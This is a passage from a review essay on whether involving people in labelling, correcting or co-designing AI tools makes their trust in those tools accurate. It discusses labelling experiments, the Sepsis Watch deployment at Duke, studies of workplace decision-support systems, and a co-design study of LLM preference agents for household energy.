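Careful labelling also made people more comfortable with the technology. The researchers measured changes relative to the fifth agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. When participants chose the objects and drew boxes, their comfort rose by 0.10 and the capability they expected of the car rose by 0.09. When they chose the objects but only typed their names, comfort rose by 0.02 and expected capability fell by 0.02. Whether involvement raised expectations evidently depended on the kind of work.

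Participants may have been judging the training data, not just valuing their own work. The largest difference concerned objects outside the six given categories, such as a no-left-turn sign. Participants' confidence that the agent would recognise these rose by 18 percentage points if they had chosen which objects to label and drawn boxes around them, but fell by about 3 points if they had drawn boxes only for the given categories. An agent trained on a wider range of carefully marked objects probably should recognise more of them.

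Mahmood and colleagues suggest that mock training could help people form accurate mental models and keep their trust at an appropriate level. Their experiment could not test this because no agent ever ran, so there was no performance to compare with participants' expectations of the agents' capabilities. A company could use the same exercise to raise confidence in an agent that fails to detect pedestrians. The participants were a convenience sample aged 18 to 35. Each compared all the agents, so some may have guessed which one the researchers expected them to prefer.

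### Labelling for a biased system

In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) told 430 participants about an AI that identified emotions from faces and had been trained on images labelled by volunteers. Some participants watched a video of another person labelling, some saw a labelling feature they could not use, and 217 labelled three faces themselves. Chen and Sundar also showed some participants how the system performed.

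Everyone then saw a sample of the training data. For some people all the labels were correct, and for others half of them were wrong. About a third of the participants saw no examples of the AI's classifications, and another third saw it classify four faces correctly. The rest saw it get two White faces right and two Black faces wrong.

People who saw correct labels thought the training data more credible, and this generally increased their trust in the AI. This pattern did not differ significantly between people who had labelled faces themselves and those who had seen someone else do it. In particular, people who had done some labelling were no more inclined to excuse a biased system because its training data was good.

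The bias did affect what people thought of the AI's competence, which the researchers call cognitive trust. Among people who saw no examples of the AI's work, cognitive trust rose from 3.4 on a seven-point scale for those who found the data least credible to 5.6 for those who found it most credible. Among those who saw the biased results, it stayed between 3.5 and 3.7 however credible they found the data, so evidence about performance overrode evidence about how the AI was made, as it should.

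Even after seeing the biased results, people who found the training data credible still felt more emotionally attached to the AI and were more willing to follow its advice. The same person could recognise that the AI was not competent and yet remain more willing to follow it because its training data looked good. Chen and Sundar measured this willingness with a questionnaire, so it is unknown whether people would actually have followed the advice.

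The experiment is a weak test of ownership, because labelling three faces is very little work. The researchers also told participants that their labels would reach the AI in about an hour, so the system they judged had not yet learned from them. The experiment did not show whether people respond differently when they volunteer, because 96% of the group that was free to skip the labelling thought it was compulsory, and all of them did it. Chen and Sundar suggest that the sample labels were so clearly good or bad that the labeller's identity could make little difference. They did not report a simple comparison of trust between people who labelled and those who did not, so labelling could still have a small general effect.

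### Describing each case to the AI

In *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement* (Gomez, Unberath and Huang, 2023), 28 participants supplied information about each case while using an AI, much as a nurse enters a patient's symptoms. This is a borderline form of involvement in development, since they did not help to train, configure or test the AI. The experiment is still relevant because participants put effort into the AI's answers without learning whether those answers were right.

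Participants had to identify uncommon birds from photographs. In one version, they asked the AI for its answer. In another, they first described at least three features of the bird, such as the colour of its wings. In a third, the AI suggested which features to describe, and participants mostly took its suggestions. The descriptions did not affect the AI's answers, which the researchers had fixed beforehand. The AI was right in five out of eight cases in every version.

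Participants accepted 34% of the AI's answers when they only asked for them, 50% when they chose which of the bird's features to describe, and 48% when the AI suggested the features. They took under 6 seconds on average to decide after describing the bird, compared with 7.5 seconds when they didn't describe it. Under-reliance fell significantly in both versions that required a description. Over-reliance rose in both, but significantly only when the AI suggested the features.

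Describing the birds did not help participants tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Those who chose the features accepted 51% of the right answers and 49% of the wrong ones. When the AI suggested the features, participants accepted 47% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Participants relied on the AI more, but they accepted about half of its answers whether those were right or wrong.

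Relying more on the AI was still reasonable for these people, who had identified fewer than one bird in five on a preliminary test. The AI was right 63% of the time, so following it would have served them better than guessing. But nobody had told them how accurate it was, and their descriptions gave them no reason to think it more accurate. As with the job-applicant ratings in Zysk and colleagues' experiment, people relied more on the answers after giving input that had no effect.

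Gomez and colleagues also use "under-reliance" in an unusual sense. They let participants answer "yes", "no" or "not sure", and counted "not sure" as disagreement. In 672 decisions, participants said "no" only 5 times and "not sure" 371 times. The descriptions mainly led participants to agree when they would otherwise have been unsure.

### Whether the task explains the opposite results

| Experiment | What users did | Did they see mistakes? | Effect on trust or reliance | Accuracy of their judgement |
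|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycutt and colleagues, faces (2020) | Repaired boxes | Yes | Lower trust | Underestimated the system |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, faces (2026) | Repaired or marked boxes | Yes | No significant difference in trust | No significant difference in estimates |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, text (2026) | Corrected topics and key words | Yes | No significant difference in trust | No significant difference in estimates |
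| He and colleagues | Debugged advice and highlights | Yes | Slightly less reliance on correct advice | Underestimated the AI before and after |
| Mahmood and colleagues | Labelled road images | No | Higher expectations after careful labelling | No performance to judge |
| Chen and Sundar | Labelled three faces | Only some, in four examples | No sign that labelling mattered | Not measured |
| Gomez and colleagues | Described birds | Not identifiably | More reliance | Accepted right and wrong answers about equally |

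The contrast may arise because correcting errors mainly shows users a tool's faults, while labelling data shows them how much effort went into the tool but not how well it works. This remains a hypothesis because none of these experiments randomly assigned people to either label data for a tool or correct the same tool's errors. The experiments also differ in their tasks, participants and measures.

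Correcting a system probably does not lower users' trust simply by showing them its mistakes. In the 2020 experiment with faces, both groups saw all 18 mistakes, so seeing them cannot explain why the group that corrected them trusted the system less, though correcting them might. In the text experiments, people also saw many mistakes, but those who corrected them trusted the program about as much as those who did not. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Smith-Renner and others in which being able to give feedback to a classifier improved people's trust in it and led them to expect it to get better. Whether people think they are fixing a system's output or teaching the system may affect their trust as much as what they see.

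Labelling does not reliably raise trust either. Naming objects without drawing boxes did not raise trust in the imaginary driving agents, and labelling three faces had no apparent effect on trust among Chen and Sundar's participants. People may respond more to the quality of the training data than to their own part in producing it. If so, seeing a sample of someone else's careful labels might raise their expectations just as much.

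Because the tools' outputs were fixed, participants' corrections also could not improve them, although improvement is a major reason for correcting a tool. Someone who spends three rounds correcting a system that never improves has some reason to doubt that it can learn. Honeycutt and colleagues also made feedback compulsory, whereas people outside the laboratory usually choose whether to give it. None of the tools resembles the AI systems that people now correct in conversation, often with an immediate and visible result.

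A small change to the face experiment would test whether repair work distorts people's memory. Researchers could ask one group to redraw the boxes on every image and another to redraw only the wrong ones. Both groups would see and repair the same mistakes, but the first would spend most of its time on images the system got right. If the first group's estimates were closer to 80%, undertrust would come from how the work was arranged. To test the explanation for labelling, researchers could have people label data for a real model, show its results on a held-out test to both the labellers and a group of newcomers, and then check whether the labellers still rate it more highly.

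## Workplace studies of tools developed with their users

Participants in most of these experiments worked with a tool for about an hour and never saw it again. Employees who help develop a tool at work may spend months on it, and afterwards they have to use it or work alongside people who do. Researchers have studied such projects for more than sixty years, but they have usually asked whether people liked and used the tool, and seldom whether people knew how often it was right.

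### Managers, farmers and the systems designed for them

King and Rodriguez (1981), in *Participative Design of Strategic Decision Support Systems*, studied managers before, during and after the introduction of a system meant to help with strategic decisions. Taking part in the design had some effect on managers' attitudes but no measurable effect on how much they used the system, and participants made no better decisions than other managers. The finding on decision quality is fairly weak evidence, because strategic decisions are rare and may take years to show results, which makes them hard to judge.

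Managers' contributions to the design affected how they later used the system. A manager who asks for a particular report will probably consult it more than other reports, and so learn more about its faults. If so, involvement could make her a good judge of that part of the system without changing her total time using the system.

The effect of involvement may also depend on whether users' input changes the design. In *User participation in decision support systems development*, Lynch and Gregor (2004) examined the development of 38 decision support systems for Australian agriculture. They argue that earlier researchers mostly asked whether users had taken part, not how much their participation had changed the design. In their account, users' influence depended on the type and depth of their participation.

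According to *A New Look at the Relationship between User Involvement in Systems Development* (Harris and Weistroffer, 2009), Lynch and Gregor interviewed mainly managers and developers, and judged a system's impact by its sales and market share. Users had influenced all but one of the high-impact systems but had little or no involvement in the low-impact ones.

The developers made these systems to sell, so most buyers had presumably taken no part in the design and did not buy them out of attachment to their own work. More likely, consulting some farmers made the systems more useful to others. But the interviews took place after the projects had finished, and the developers of a successful product may remember listening to users more than they actually did.

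Sales are also a poor guide to quality. More than half of the low-impact systems had reasonable technical results, so some may have given sound advice that few farmers saw. Sales figures cannot show whether the other farmers undertrusted the systems, had never heard of them or had no use for them.

### What reviewers counted as success

Reviewers have disagreed about whether involving users makes systems more successful. According to Harris and Weistroffer, a review of studies from 1959 to 1981 found that only about a third showed a positive link between participation and some measure of success. A review of 19 studies from 1982 to 1992 found a link in slightly more than a third, while a 1999 review of 25 studies found a positive relationship overall. Harris and Weistroffer then reviewed 28 studies from 1996 to 2009, and all but one reported that involvement made systems more successful.

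They suggest that developers may have become better at involving users, or that the newer systems were more complex and so benefited more from users' help. They acknowledge that the studies defined success differently and that they accepted each study's definition. Seventeen of the 28 studies included user satisfaction in their measures of success. Lawrence and colleagues' forecasting experiment was the only study to judge success by the accuracy of forecasts, and the only one without a favourable result.

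Some of the favourable results are weaker than the total suggests. In a 1996 laboratory experiment by Saleem, 60 statistics students had a large or small part in developing a prototype. Harris and Weistroffer count this as evidence that participation increases acceptance, but the effects they quote for participation alone were not significant (p = 0.20 for satisfaction and 0.71 for use). Participation made a clear difference only when Saleem took users' expertise into account. Users who knew the subject well were less willing to accept a system if they had little say in it. Saleem's separate survey of 64 organisations did find an overall effect.

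Another weakness of surveys is that the same person often reports both how involved they were and how much they like the result. Foster and Franz avoided this in 1999 by questioning systems analysts as well as users. Users who considered themselves more involved were also more accepting of the system, but the analysts' ratings of those users' involvement did not correlate with acceptance. Harris and Weistroffer conclude that what matters is users' own perception of their involvement. Alternatively, people who like a system may remember having had more say in it, in which case some of the correlation in other surveys would not result from what users did.

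Findings can also depend on when researchers question users. Pries-Heje interviewed 18 managers, users and consultants five times while a company introduced a software system to run its operations. Users began with very positive attitudes, became resistant, then rejected the system, but had accepted it again by the end of the project. A researcher who visited once could have reported either enthusiasm or hostility. If users' estimates of a tool's accuracy change similarly, a single measurement of their calibration gap could also be misleading.

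The best evidence on cause and effect in the review comes from a 1997 field experiment in which Hunton and Beeler randomly assigned 516 accounting staff in 162 offices to three groups. The first group gave opinions that could influence the design of a system, the second gave opinions after the decisions had been made, and the third gave none. Average scores on a questionnaire about how much the system mattered to them rose by 1.26, 0.47 and 0.03 points, respectively. But late payments to suppliers, the measure of performance, fell by about 5.9 percentage points in the first group and by 4.7 in each of the others.

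Consulting people without giving them real influence therefore made the system matter more to them but didn't improve their work. Real influence improved their work, either because the system was better or because people tried harder. Trying harder could have a large effect. In a laboratory experiment by Hunton and Price that year, professional data-entry staff who could both discuss and choose features of a new input screen completed 55% more work with it than staff who had no say. Neither experiment measured how well people thought the system worked.

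Users who take part in developing a tool do not always examine it closely. Kirsch and Beath interviewed 43 people from eight software projects and found that some users mainly deferred to the developers. As these users' confidence grew, they more often accepted the developers' suggestions as professional advice. Such users may still know little about the tool's errors at the end of a project, even if they know the developers well.

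### Workers' forecasts in a vending machine algorithm

These systems mostly predate machine learning. Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, tested a machine-learning algorithm in a field experiment at a company that runs drinks vending machines in the Tokyo area. Each week the algorithm recommended products for each machine, then used that week's sales to update its estimates of what would sell. Workers decided for themselves what to stock.

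In the later of its two summaries of the experiment, Kawaguchi's employer, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023), reports that the algorithm raised revenue in simulations but not in the field, because workers mostly did not follow it. Kawaguchi likewise found that the effects on sales were largely similar to the effects on what workers stocked.

Kawaguchi also asked some workers to predict how well new products would sell, and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting point. This made these workers more willing to follow its advice, though HKUST describes the increase as slight.

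The workers may have complied more because their predictions changed the advice, not because they trusted the algorithm more. Suppose a worker expects a new lemon tea to outsell a new coffee. If the algorithm starts without his prediction, it may recommend the coffee, and he ignores it. If it starts with his prediction, it may recommend the tea, which he meant to stock anyway. He now follows the advice but trusts the algorithm no more than before. To rule this out, researchers would need to check whether workers followed the advice more often even when it still disagreed with their own predictions.

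In the earlier summary, from HKUST (2022), high performers were more likely than others to ignore the algorithm's plain advice, but also more likely to follow it once it included their predictions. They may have appreciated being consulted. It is equally possible that they were right both times, in which case their reliance was well calibrated throughout. A worker who already chooses well has less to gain from an algorithm's advice, and that worker's predictions should improve the algorithm more than a poor forecaster's would. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how accurate each version of the algorithm was for each worker.

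Workers had a financial incentive to increase sales, but their compliance with the advice was low. The main reason they gave was the extra work, so low compliance was not simply a sign of distrust.

Kawaguchi also found that workers who adopted the algorithm's advice avoided using it on high-traffic machines and concentrated on machines with volatile sales. This could be sensible, since a worker's own judgement is probably least reliable where sales are hard to predict, and a bad recommendation costs most where there are many customers. Workers whom the company let make fewer decisions followed the algorithm more, but including their predictions in it affected them less. Unlike the main result, these patterns do not come from random assignment, so other differences between workers or machines may explain them.

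### Sepsis Watch

Sepsis Watch is one of the best-documented examples of clinicians helping to develop a machine-learning tool. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced it in November 2018 to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the hospital built it. Every hour, a deep-learning model estimates the risk of sepsis for each adult in the emergency department. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team monitors the results on a tablet and calls the doctor in charge about high-risk patients, and the doctor decides whether to treat them.

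A group of front-line clinicians proposed the project in 2015, and clinicians took part at every stage. They chose the definition of sepsis that the system would use and the time limits for each measurement. They wanted alerts to be right as often as possible, even if that meant using a model whose predictions could not be explained. Nurses met repeatedly with the interface designers to work through successive versions of the application. The first version let users hide a patient for 12 hours by "snoozing" them, but the second kept every patient visible.

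Clinicians also tested the system, which ran on live data for three months before the launch. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay to check the alert threshold. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) adds that the first four people to get access in this period were clinical experts who had helped design the system. This early access was meant to help them develop an intuition for the system and prepare them to train others.

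This testing gave the clinicians a chance to learn that the model overstated the risk for patients it marked in red. It did this when a patient's risk score was above 60%, so anyone who took the score at face value would have expected at least 60 of every 100 red patients to develop sepsis, but only about 20 did. Fifty cases are enough to correct that expectation. If each alert had a 20% chance of being right, there is about a 95% chance that the reviewers would have found between 5 and 15 correct alerts, when the scores implied at least 30.

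A tool whose alerts are usually wrong can still be useful, because a doctor can check on a patient quickly and untreated sepsis can kill. A well-calibrated doctor would take each alert seriously but expect most to be false, so the rate at which doctors agreed with the alerts would be weak evidence of whether they trusted the model too much or too little.

Nobody appears to have measured whether clinicians' trust was accurate. The hospital's weekly reports covered the number of patients the system listed and how often staff gave the recommended treatments on time. The planned clinical trial's main outcome was also timely treatment, and its secondary outcomes included deaths and length of stay. Staff could meet the hospital's goals on all these measures while holding mistaken views about the model.

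The closest thing to evidence is a remark by Sendak and colleagues that clinicians may have trusted the model too much early on and then "re-calibrated over time". The team examined how clinicians used the system, and an anthropologist carried out 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation, but Sendak and colleagues do not report asking clinicians how accurate they thought the model was. If the remark is right, two years of clinicians' involvement did not prevent the staff as a whole from overtrusting the model at first, and experience using it did more to correct their trust.

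Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed 15 users of a machine learning system between January and April 2019. Three of the eight nurses and one of the seven doctors had helped to develop it. Nurses spoke positively of its accuracy, while doctors trusted it less and complained of missed cases and false alarms. Sandhu and colleagues did not compare users who had helped develop the system with those who had not, and they call for larger surveys that do. They also warn that including people who helped develop it may have made the findings too favourable.

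Comparing nurses with doctors does not isolate the effect of involvement in development. More of the nurses had taken part, but nurses also used the application themselves and received data on its success, while doctors mostly encountered it through phone calls that interrupted their work.

The doctors' doubts may also have been well founded. One said that a call from Sepsis Watch would follow an hour after every order for blood cultures. Sendak and colleagues confirm that the model's inputs included steps that clinicians take when they already suspect sepsis, such as giving antibiotics. An alert triggered by such steps could be correct but give the doctor no new information. This doctor seems to have understood that limitation, whether or not he or she helped develop the model.

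Several doctors asked to hear about patients whose sepsis they had missed and the system had caught, and Sandhu and colleagues suggest that such feedback would build trust. It probably would, but doctors who saw only cases where the system was right and they were wrong could end up trusting it too much. Sandhu and colleagues themselves argue that hospitals should aim for the best level of trust rather than the highest, so that clinicians remain somewhat sceptical.

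### Colleagues who took no part

Only a few of a tool's users can usually help develop it, so organisations often hope that those few will persuade the rest. Duke relied on this approach when it launched Sepsis Watch. In the four weeks before the launch, the statisticians and developers had little contact with front-line staff. Instead, Sendak and colleagues report, the doctors and nurses who had worked on the design promoted trust in the tool among their peers, and clinicians presented it as a home-grown solution. The nurse on duty when it went live had also helped design it.

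A colleague who recommends a system can pass on what she learned about it or only her enthusiasm. If she says that four out of five red alerts will be false alarms but that the fifth is worth the trouble, her listeners will know roughly what to expect. If she says only that the system is good and that the hospital's own staff built it, they may trust it more without knowing anything about its errors. They would then resemble the committed users in MacKenzie's certainty trough, who know only what the producers tell them.

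Written information can mislead people too. The Duke team gave clinicians a one-page sheet describing the model's purpose, tests and limits, and warning against using it in intensive care without further evaluation. The sheet listed a score of 0.943 from one test, which was the probability that the model would rank a random patient who developed sepsis above a random patient who did not. A doctor who thought this meant 94% of alerts were right would have overestimated their accuracy by 74 percentage points. Clinicians who had reviewed cases themselves were less likely to make that mistake.

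*From resistance to reliance* (Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 radiologists at hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich, all of whom had experience with AI. Ten said they were more likely to trust a system if colleagues had contributed to its training, validation or local testing, because this would make it clinically relevant. More of them mentioned the system's accuracy and reliability (17) or the reputation of the institution behind it (16).

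Of these contributions, local testing gives the best evidence of how a system performs at a radiologist's own hospital. Chupetlovska and colleagues counted all the contributions together, so it is unclear whether the ten radiologists were asking for evidence or just for reassurance.

The interviews also recorded what radiologists said would affect their trust, not how they behaved. Two of the 18 said a reputable developer might get them to try a system, but that they would adopt it only if it proved accurate. Seven had helped to train, test or develop AI, which may have raised their opinion of such work. Five of the 23 radiologists invited did not take part, and the researchers suspect those who volunteered were more interested in AI than most.

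Kluy, Deml and Roesler's *From Input to Interaction*, a preliminary experiment from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tested whether just hearing about human involvement in training an AI affects trust in it. The researchers told some participants that people had played a large part in the training and others that people had played a small part. The 122 participants, who had no AI expertise, then used the AI to help them look for the odd image in a set, though some sets had none. They rated the AI's trustworthiness after reading the description and again after using it for 40 rounds.

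People who heard that humans had been heavily involved thought the AI more trustworthy at first and depended on it more. The difference in trust ratings disappeared after they used it. Their own experience seems to have replaced the impression they got from the description, as evidence about performance should. Ratings also fell overall, though they had started quite high.

The greater dependence matters more for calibration, because the description didn't include how often the AI was right. The AI was apparently correct in 90% of rounds, and participants working with it were correct in 88.6% on average, slightly less often than if they had always followed it. Some of them could have gained by depending on it more, but the same description would presumably have increased dependence on a worse AI just as much. Some participants said they had followed the AI, while others had studied the images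 carefully.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to a hospital. The participants had no colleagues among the developers, and they found out about the AI's mistakes within half an hour. A doctor may go weeks without seeing a case that reveals an error, so a favourable first impression could last much longer. Kluy and colleagues also suggest that the content of the description may have had little effect on people's ratings, which would make the first result less certain.

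A tool can also be used in places where nobody helped develop it. Duke extended Sepsis Watch to two community hospitals in June 2019. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the model in the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health. They examined its predictions, not the staff's trust in them. Such tests are necessary because the clinicians at Duke had learned how the model behaved with their own patients. Even if their confidence was well calibrated at Duke, it is only indirect evidence of how the model will perform elsewhere.

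### Volunteers and better-fitting tools

Employees who join a development project often differ from those who don't, which can distort even a study that measures calibration. Suppose a hospital asks 40 nurses to help develop a tool. Ten accept, and they expect it to be right 85% of the time on average, while the other 30 expect 70%. The finished tool is right 80% of the time, and nobody has changed their mind. The involved nurses therefore overestimate its accuracy by an average of 5 points, and the others underestimate it by 10. An evaluator who measured calibration only at the end might wrongly conclude that involvement had made the nurses better judges of the tool.

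Asking everyone for an estimate at the start would expose this mistake. It would be better to invite more volunteers than the project needs and choose among them at random, since those left out would be equally keen. Hunton and Beeler's experiment shows that random assignment is possible in a working organisation, but it is not always practical. Sendak and colleagues considered several ways of randomising the evaluation of Sepsis Watch and decided against them, partly because the small group of trained users might have influenced the comparison group. They chose instead to compare results before and after the launch.

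Tools developed with users may also suit their work better, which gives people good reasons to like and use them that are unrelated to accuracy. After the launch of Sepsis Watch, for example, the team raised the limit on nurses' comments from 80 characters to 200, and had the nurses telephone a patient's bedside nurse directly instead of going through a coordinator. Nurses who found the system more convenient after these changes were right to think better of it, but the changes did not make the model's predictions more accurate, so the nurses had no reason to think its alerts were correct more often.

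Measures of adoption cannot separate these judgements, because a nurse may use a system more often either for its convenience or for its predictions. At Duke, Sandhu and colleagues could have separated them by also asking each nurse and doctor they interviewed how many of 100 patients marked in red would turn out to have sepsis, and comparing the answers with the model's record of about 20. This would have measured calibration, but with only four interviewees who had helped to develop the system, the result would have been little more than an anecdote.

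## Co-design studies that compare participants' confidence with independent checks

To find out whether involved users trust a tool too much, researchers must measure both the users' confidence in it and its performance on a held-out test. Few co-design projects, in which designers and the people concerned develop a tool together, have done both. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, came close in a small study of household energy. Twelve people in the UK each helped make an AI agent to represent their preferences. Ten strongly agreed that their agent represented them well, but the agents often answered new questions differently from the participants.

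A preference agent is a large language model given a written description of a person and instructed to answer as that person would. It might one day choose its owner's electricity tariff or decide whether the supplier may turn down the heating. The clinic's appointment tool predicts an event that anyone can check, but a preference agent predicts its owner's opinion. Only the owner, who also helped to make the agent, can say whether its prediction is right.

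### How participants made their agents

Fell recruited the participants online in October 2025, choosing people who differed in age, home technology and experience with AI. They first completed a survey about their values, personality, home and finances. GPT-5, running in Microsoft 365 Copilot, turned each person's answers into a draft description that addressed them as "you".

Each participant then worked on the description with Fell in an online interview of up to an hour. Many of their corrections toned down flattering statements. The draft called one man environmentally responsible, but he said that whether he really was "is another matter". People also added facts they thought the agent should know, such as a health condition that made it risky to turn the heating down.

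Next they tested the agent on two or three scenarios. One was a budget tariff that would take a third off electricity bills but cut off power for cookers, kettles and electric heaters from 4pm to 7pm on winter weekdays. The participant answered first and then saw the agent's answer. If the answers differed significantly, Fell gave the participant's comments to the language model, which proposed changes to the description. If there was time, the agent then answered the same question again.

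Sometimes a small change to the description was enough. But the agents kept supporting a social tariff, a discount for households on certain benefits, until the description specifically said that the person preferred other kinds of help. Fell warns that such changes risk overfitting, or tailoring the description to the test questions instead of the person. If the description says that a person opposes social tariffs, her agent will oppose them too, but this doesn't show that it can predict her other views, so repeating the same question after the change is not a held-out test.

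By the end of the interview, eight participants spoke positively of their agent, two gave mixed views and two were more critical. Several put a figure on how much the agent had captured, with one saying "pretty much 99%" of everything and another about 75%. They were describing how much of themselves they recognised in the agent, whereas measuring a calibration gap requires predictions of how often it would give the same answer as they would.

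### The agents' answers to new questions

In a later survey, participants responded to five new scenarios set in 2035, and Fell had the agents respond to the same ones separately. The survey also asked participants whether the final version of their agent represented their preferences well. Ten strongly agreed, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed, so at least two of the four people with mixed or critical views in the interview must have strongly agreed in the survey. None of them had seen how their agent answered the new questions.

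People and their agents differed most on a proposal to make all electric cars charge 25% more slowly during long periods of low renewable generation. Whenever they took opposite sides, the person opposed the proposal and the agent supported it. People who opposed it worried that their car would not be ready when they needed it, perhaps urgently. The agents focused on the benefits for the electricity grid. The interviews had not covered electric cars, so the agents had no information about their owners' views on the subject. When agents lacked such details, they tended to appeal to the person's "core values".

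A modified version of the proposal would let households pay £10 a day to keep charging at full speed. Most people took the same side on this question, and their agents usually did too. Fell found the same pattern elsewhere, with agents matching their owners best when the owners agreed with one another.

An agent's answer matching its owner's is weak evidence that the agent represents that person. Suppose 11 of 12 people oppose a proposal, and all 12 agents oppose it without using what their owners told them. Eleven agents will match their owners. If the people had split six to six, the same agents would match only half of them. Someone who saw only her own agent's answers could not tell whether it agreed with her because of what she had told it or because it would have given anyone that answer.

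The agents also resembled one another much more than the people did. In one scenario, a school offered cheap solar power and asked buyers to accept a smaller discount to help fund its summer activities. People asked for very different discounts, but the agents' requests clustered around the middle of the scale. Some people neither supported nor opposed certain proposals, but no agent chose that option, and the agents gave "strong" answers more often. In the interviews, every agent reached a definite conclusion, although the agents were instructed to include hesitations and contradictions if the person thought that way.

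Most disagreements were moderate, and a person and an agent took strongly opposite positions only once. But the agents varied greatly in quality. Some took the same side as their owner on every question, and others on almost none. Ten of the 12 owners gave the highest possible rating, so it was impossible to tell the good agents from the bad ones by the ratings.

Fell attributes the uniformity partly to language models' training text, which may link ideas so consistently that a personal description has little effect. For example, the agents seemed to respond as if anyone who values fairness would support a social tariff. Developers also train models to be helpful and balanced, which may discourage indecisive answers.

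A much larger project found a similar weakness in agents that people had not co-designed. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 preregistered studies that compared people's answers with those of "digital twins", language models given each person's answers to an earlier survey. According to *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), the earlier survey had more than 500 questions, yet the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20 across 164 outcomes. The twins did only modestly better than a model given no information about the person.

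A twin can score well on average while capturing little about the individual. Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as one minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. If half of a group answers 3 on a scale from 1 to 7 and half answers 5, a twin that always answers 4 is off by 1 each time and scores 0.83, even though it doesn't distinguish anyone from anyone else. These results support Fell's finding that such agents are too uniform, but they don't show whether helping to make an agent leads people to overtrust it.

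### The "overtrust engine"

Fell argues that co-design can act as an "overtrust engine", a four-part process that raises people's trust in an agent while hiding its systematic faults.

The first is that owners did limited testing, which usually ended well. Suppose an owner would agree with her agent's answers to 60% of new questions. In three tests, she would most likely agree with two answers and disagree with one. She corrects the description, and the agent passes the failed test on its second attempt. She has now seen it succeed on all three questions, although it may be no better on questions about other subjects. People who corrected the face detector, by contrast, never saw it improve.

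The second is the Barnum effect, people's tendency to see a general statement as specifically about them when told it is personal. An agent that says it wants choice and transparency will suit almost anyone. Participants had also watched their own details go into the description, which may have made its general statements seem more personal.

Recognising their own examples or turns of phrase could mislead people in a similar way. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an earlier study that compared ways of imitating a person using a decade of private messages. Training the model further on those messages captured the person's everyday style better, but methods that looked up relevant information did better on opinions and preferences. An agent can therefore sound like its owner while misrepresenting her views.

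The third part is participants' wish for the agent to succeed. They tended to be excited when it agreed with them and disappointed when it didn't, so they may have remembered its successes better than its failures. Fell suggests the IKEA effect may have contributed.

The last is that a flattering answer is appealing. One participant wanted the social tariff to charge different prices at different times of day, partly to discourage people from watching television all day. The agent pointed out that some households would struggle to change when they used electricity. The participant conceded the point and said that the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". The agent had offered a more considerate opinion than the one the participant had stated, and the participant was happy to adopt it.

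### Participants who moved towards their agent's view

Four people described an answer from their agent as "better", and some changed their view to match it. Fell therefore distinguishes three ways a person and an agent can come to agree: the agent moves towards the person's view, the person moves towards the agent's, or both move.

An agent can appear more accurate without changing if its owner's opinions move toward its own. Suppose an agent agrees with its owner on six questions out of ten, and its arguments then persuade her on two more, so that they agree on eight. If she keeps her new opinions, the agent represents her better than before. But if she returns to her old ones a week later, they agree on only six again, though she may still remember it agreeing with her on eight.

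A change of mind can also be an improvement. One participant opposed automated control of household appliances until the agent's answer helped him see that he objected to control by other people. He was happy to manage his own electricity use with smart controls. A good adviser might have helped him in the same way. But the agents' answers leaned in similar directions, so if many people used them, they could push a whole population's opinions towards the model's usual answers. No individual user would notice, because each sees only one agent.

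Changing an agent's description after an interview did not always help the agent match the participant's views later. One participant rejected social tariffs in the interview, and Fell added this to the description. In the later survey, the agent opposed a proposal for a discounted tariff, but the participant was neutral. Either the agent had applied the opinion too broadly or the participant's opinion had changed.

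### How much of Fell's argument the evidence supports

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that co-design caused the high ratings. Almost all the participants liked the draft description before they had corrected anything. Most were also positive about being represented by an AI, perhaps because people who volunteer for a study of energy and AI tend to be interested in both. A second group could have rated agents made from the survey alone. If that group had been equally satisfied, the cause would have been something other than the interview. The same researcher conducted the interviews, operated the model and classified the comments, and participants may have been reluctant to criticise an agent they had just spent an hour making with its designer.

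Fell made no statistical inferences from its small sample, and its figures are not estimates of how common overtrust is. The study also did not test the four parts of the "engine" separately. Researchers could test for the Barnum effect, for example, by telling people that answers from a stranger's agent came from their own agent and seeing whether they liked those answers as much as their own agent's real answers.

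People's preferences on unfamiliar subjects are also unstable, so the survey answers are not a fixed standard for scoring the agents. If people repeated their yes-or-no answers only 80% of the time, an agent that always gave its owner's original answer would still appear wrong in a fifth of cases. Participants were also answering hypothetical questions, since Fell's list of their home technology includes solar panels and smart thermostats but no electric cars. Fell accepts this and does not conclude that participants mistakenly thought their agents were accurate.

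Participants' high ratings were understandable, because they never saw the results that might have changed their minds. They were also asked whether the agent did "a good job", and a person could strongly agree with that while expecting the agent to be wrong fairly often. Fell's data therefore do not measure a calibration gap, and "overtrust" is an interpretation of the difference between the ratings and the answers.

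The findings about the agents as a group are more secure. Unstable opinions should produce disagreements in both directions, but on electric cars every disagreement about which side to take went the same way. Unstable opinions also cannot easily explain why no agent was ever neutral. All the agents used one model, so agents using other models might behave differently, but Fell cites similar uniformity in a wide variety of models. The study also shows that people can be very satisfied with an agent they helped to make even when its answers often differ from theirs. It does not show whether they would have been less satisfied with an agent someone else had made for them.

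### Food donations and a test that participants saw

In an earlier project, *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) gave participants much better evidence about what they had made. The project was with 412 Food Rescue, an organisation whose volunteers take donated food to places such as shelters and food pantries. Staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations helped build an algorithm that recommends where each donation should go.

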